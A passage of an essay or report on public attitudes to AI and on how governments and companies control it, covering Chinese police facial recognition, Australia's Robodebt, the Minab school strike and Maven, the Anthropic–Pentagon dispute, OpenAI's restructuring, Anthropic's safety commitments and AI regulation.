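The American public is much more pessimistic about AI than experts are. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among the public, 24 percent expected AI to benefit them personally and 43 percent expected it to harm them, while 76 percent of the experts expected to benefit. In a June 2025 Pew survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 percent said they were more excited than concerned.

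These answers are compatible with a consumer surplus of $172 billion, because a person can like a chatbot today and fear what AI will do to jobs, elections or children over the next twenty years. Many TikTok users gave almost exactly that pair of answers. Among the users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed in March 2026, about 20 percent thought job automation very or somewhat likely, and 64 percent thought it unlikely. But these users already used AI and answered surveys online, so they probably felt more comfortable with AI than most people.

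Opinion of AI varies widely between countries. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites Ipsos polls in which 83 percent of people in China and 80 percent in Indonesia said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. Online polls in poorer countries reach mainly educated city-dwellers, which exaggerates the difference. Attitudes may also differ because most Chinese adults have seen new technology arrive with rapidly rising incomes, while many Americans associate it with factory closures.

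Young people use AI heavily and for personal matters. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported the results in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who treated it as a friend were lonelier than the others, but the survey doesn't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to it for company.

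Discontent has become political in the United States. Protesters gathered outside the Nasdaq building while Anthropic's founders rang the opening bell, and *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* suggests that a movement against data centres may have helped the Democrats win the midterm elections that month. People who live beside a data centre put up with the noise and may pay more for electricity, while the people who benefit from it can live anywhere.

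## Cases of governments and companies in control of AI

Americans who disliked data centres could vote against them in November 2026. Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, and protest is one of the few ways they can pressure local officials. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI is helping the police suppress protest.

### Facial recognition in China

The researchers combined 9,267 news reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local authorities bought. They identified 28,023 contracts, out of nearly three million government contracts, in which police and other security agencies had hired facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province wanted a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

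Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That alone doesn't show that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force. So Beraja and colleagues looked only at the unrest that could be predicted from the weather, using the combinations of 18 weather measurements that a statistical program found predicted it best. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, and it has little to do with police budgets. The effect of this predicted unrest on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

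It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, since police buy most where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore compared how much unrest followed when the weather favoured it in places with more and less of the technology. An extra standard deviation of facial recognition cut the effect of such weather on unrest by a quarter, and by more than half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. The researchers also detected no effect from AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks, so the reduction probably came from policing rather than from better local government in general.

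This second result is weaker than the first. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI in each place was not random, and in two of the four versions of the estimate, the reduction of a quarter is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. People who stay at home may be just as angry as before. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

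A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, real example of the step in the dependence argument where a ruler needs fewer people to keep order.

The policy benefited the firms. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these were for shops and other private customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting, and other firms didn't seem to lose anything. The policy was a success in terms of total output but a failure in terms of people's control over their own lives, and the innovation that accelerationists value did nothing to correct that failure.

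The study doesn't compare China with a democracy, where police might have bought the same cameras and faced lawsuits over them. Most other evidence about who controls AI is weaker, since it comes from single events that people know about only because something went wrong or two powerful parties quarrelled in public. A benefits office whose software pays everyone correctly doesn't make the news. Such cases can show that something is possible, and often how it happened, but not how common it is or what would have happened under a different owner.

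### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a democracy can misuse even a simple program. From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records to find those who had been overpaid. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only the total for the year, so the program divided that total by 26.

If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, the program would assume an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. It would treat the benefits as overpaid unless the person could prove otherwise with payslips that might be years old. Staff had once checked about 20,000 such cases a year, and at its peak the automated scheme produced about that many letters a week.

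Several people tried to stop it early on. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income this way was probably unlawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department kept sending letters and didn't file an appeal, which would have led to a public ruling. It gave in only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

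The government repaid the money it had collected, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. After the 2022 election, a new government set up a royal commission, which called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. The commission had heard from two mothers whose sons killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

More capable software could easily have avoided the arithmetic error. But officials had been warned about it before the scheme began, and they kept it because they expected it to save money. They had no reason to listen until a court, an election and an inquiry eventually gave them one. That took four years, during which most people who got a letter had no lawyer and simply paid.

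### The school in Minab

People have no time to appeal a mistake in a military system. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials as saying that the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. Later reports put the number of children killed at about 120. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran doesn't have.

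Other facts are not seriously disputed. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separated the two by 2016, and the school had its own website. The American military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, to choose targets. The system combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, and recommends what to strike and with which weapon. Military Times reported that Anthropic's Claude, built into Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

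AI's share of the blame is much less certain. The Pentagon has investigated but had not published its findings by late November, so the public account comes largely from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. By their account, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* explains, recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at US Central Command relied on Maven and expected it to detect out-of-date intelligence. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

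Palantir responds that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House rejected the mission's work.

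If the officials are right, people made each mistake, but they made some of them because fast software let them approve more targets than they could check. "Humans, not AI" is therefore a poor way to divide the blame. With a slower schedule and a full civilian-protection team, people using the same software might well have spared the school.

The case also gives some support to the argument for better AI. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine old intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some. Software that did this in February might have saved the children, but the people in charge had asked for speed first.

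### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The day before the strike, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. The military kept using it in the bombing campaign because it was deeply built into military systems, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

Anthropic and the U.S. government disagreed over who sets the limits on military AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor stop it by technical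 means.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use an emergency law to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is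 essential to it.

Anthropic refused. Hegseth then applied the label and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and got opposite results.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's written case had relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic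 might mean well, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add to the restrictions it already builds into Claude. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies can still use it.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

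The Pentagon had a better argument than the threats it made. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier that could decide in wartime which missions its product will support would have a power nobody elected it to hold. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

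Competition also weakened Anthropic's limits. At the February meeting Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. A limit that one company sets protects the public only while the customer needs that company, whereas a law against the same two uses would bind every supplier.

### Whether the state is the greater danger

These cases support the accelerationists' objection that the state is the most dangerous holder of power. Chinese police suppressed protest, Australian officials invented debts, and the American military hit a school and then tried to ruin a company that disagreed with it.

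Several groups that usually oppose regulation took Anthropic's side. The libertarian Cato Institute and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, were among the co-signers of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists briefs from the Foundation for American Innovation, four technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes another brief, in which 17 former officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted.

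Accelerationists are right that states did the harm, but private firms built Maven and the Chinese surveillance systems and sold them willingly. When anyone stopped the state or held it to account, it was a court or an inquiry, not a competitor.

The Pentagon dispute also shows that a government can coerce companies without regulating them. Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". By then, his administration had spent nine months trying to drive a leading American AI company out of defence work. A published rule that applied to every company would have given officials less room to single one out.

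### OpenAI's non-profit

AI companies have promised to limit themselves, and OpenAI made the most ambitious promise. It began as a non-profit in 2015. When it needed more money in 2019, it set up a company under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. Any returns above the caps would go to the non-profit, to be used for humanity's benefit.

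The caps would have mattered most if AGI had made the company enormously rich. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion and could earn at most ten times that. If the company produced $130 billion, they would take $100 billion and leave the non-profit with $30 billion, or 23 percent. If it produced $10 trillion, they would still get $100 billion, and the non-profit would get 99 percent.

The non-profit's control of OpenAI failed its first serious test in November 2023. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but in practice the people who could take the staff and computing power elsewhere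 had control.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the company. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise non-profits in those states, examined the plan. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. Under the restructuring it completed that October, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Without the two attorneys general, the non-profit would probably have kept much less control.

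But OpenAI removed the caps. The foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a right to more if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. In the example above, a 26 percent stake would bring it $34 billion in the modest case, slightly more than under the caps. In the $10 trillion case it would bring $2.6 trillion, about a quarter of what the foundation would have received under the caps, though the right to extra shares would add something. OpenAI can reply that it could not have raised enough money with the caps in place, and that a large stake in a successful company is worth more than all the profits of one that never succeeds. But the caps were designed for the case of very large profits, and in that case the public gave up most of its claim. After the change, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's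 directors have to supervise themselves.

### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's most important promise was a self-imposed one. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, and a commitment to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

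Two months later Anthropic did hold back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for this judgement in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear gain in finding them. On June 9 Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders thus got a head start of about two months, and a private company decided by itself which organisations received it.

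Critics think this record is inadequate. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Over 1,000 people signed within a week.

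The companies say they take the danger seriously. In late November Anthropic told Axios that it may slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model for internal use doesn't make it safe. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. In a reply to critics quoted by TheZvi, Amodei pointed out that he has written against AI companies seizing power. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, also warned in November that humanity might lose control of self-improving systems. According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

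In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted these measures.

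No law required Anthropic's six-week training delay, and it has a financial cost for a company eleven days after a stock-market listing. But the delay gains only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's modelling in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the six weeks. The delay may matter mainly as a precedent, if other companies follow it. Anthropic can also cancel it at any time, as it cancelled its promise to pause.

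### Lobbying and law

A law could hold every AI company to the same limits, but the industry it would restrain is paying for much of the debate over what it should contain. Andreessen and Brockman's political fund, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. McQue notes that it also campaigns against candidates who want regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI rules. Accelerationists see Anthropic as a "bootlegger" in Andreessen's sense, meaning a company that supports regulation because it stands to profit from it.

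The federal government mostly opposes new rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He has since softened his tone. In October 2026 he set up a task force on superintelligence, and in early November Reuters reported that he didn't mind "guardrails" if they did not leave the country far behind China. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee it. Common Dreams reported that Sanders wants the new Democratic majority to take up these measures, but Trump could veto them.

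American states have gone further than Congress. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow it, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. The California law makes the promises in a developer's plan binding, but the developer may withdraw them by rewriting the plan, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

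The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But the act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so it would not apply to a European army's use of a targeting system like Maven.
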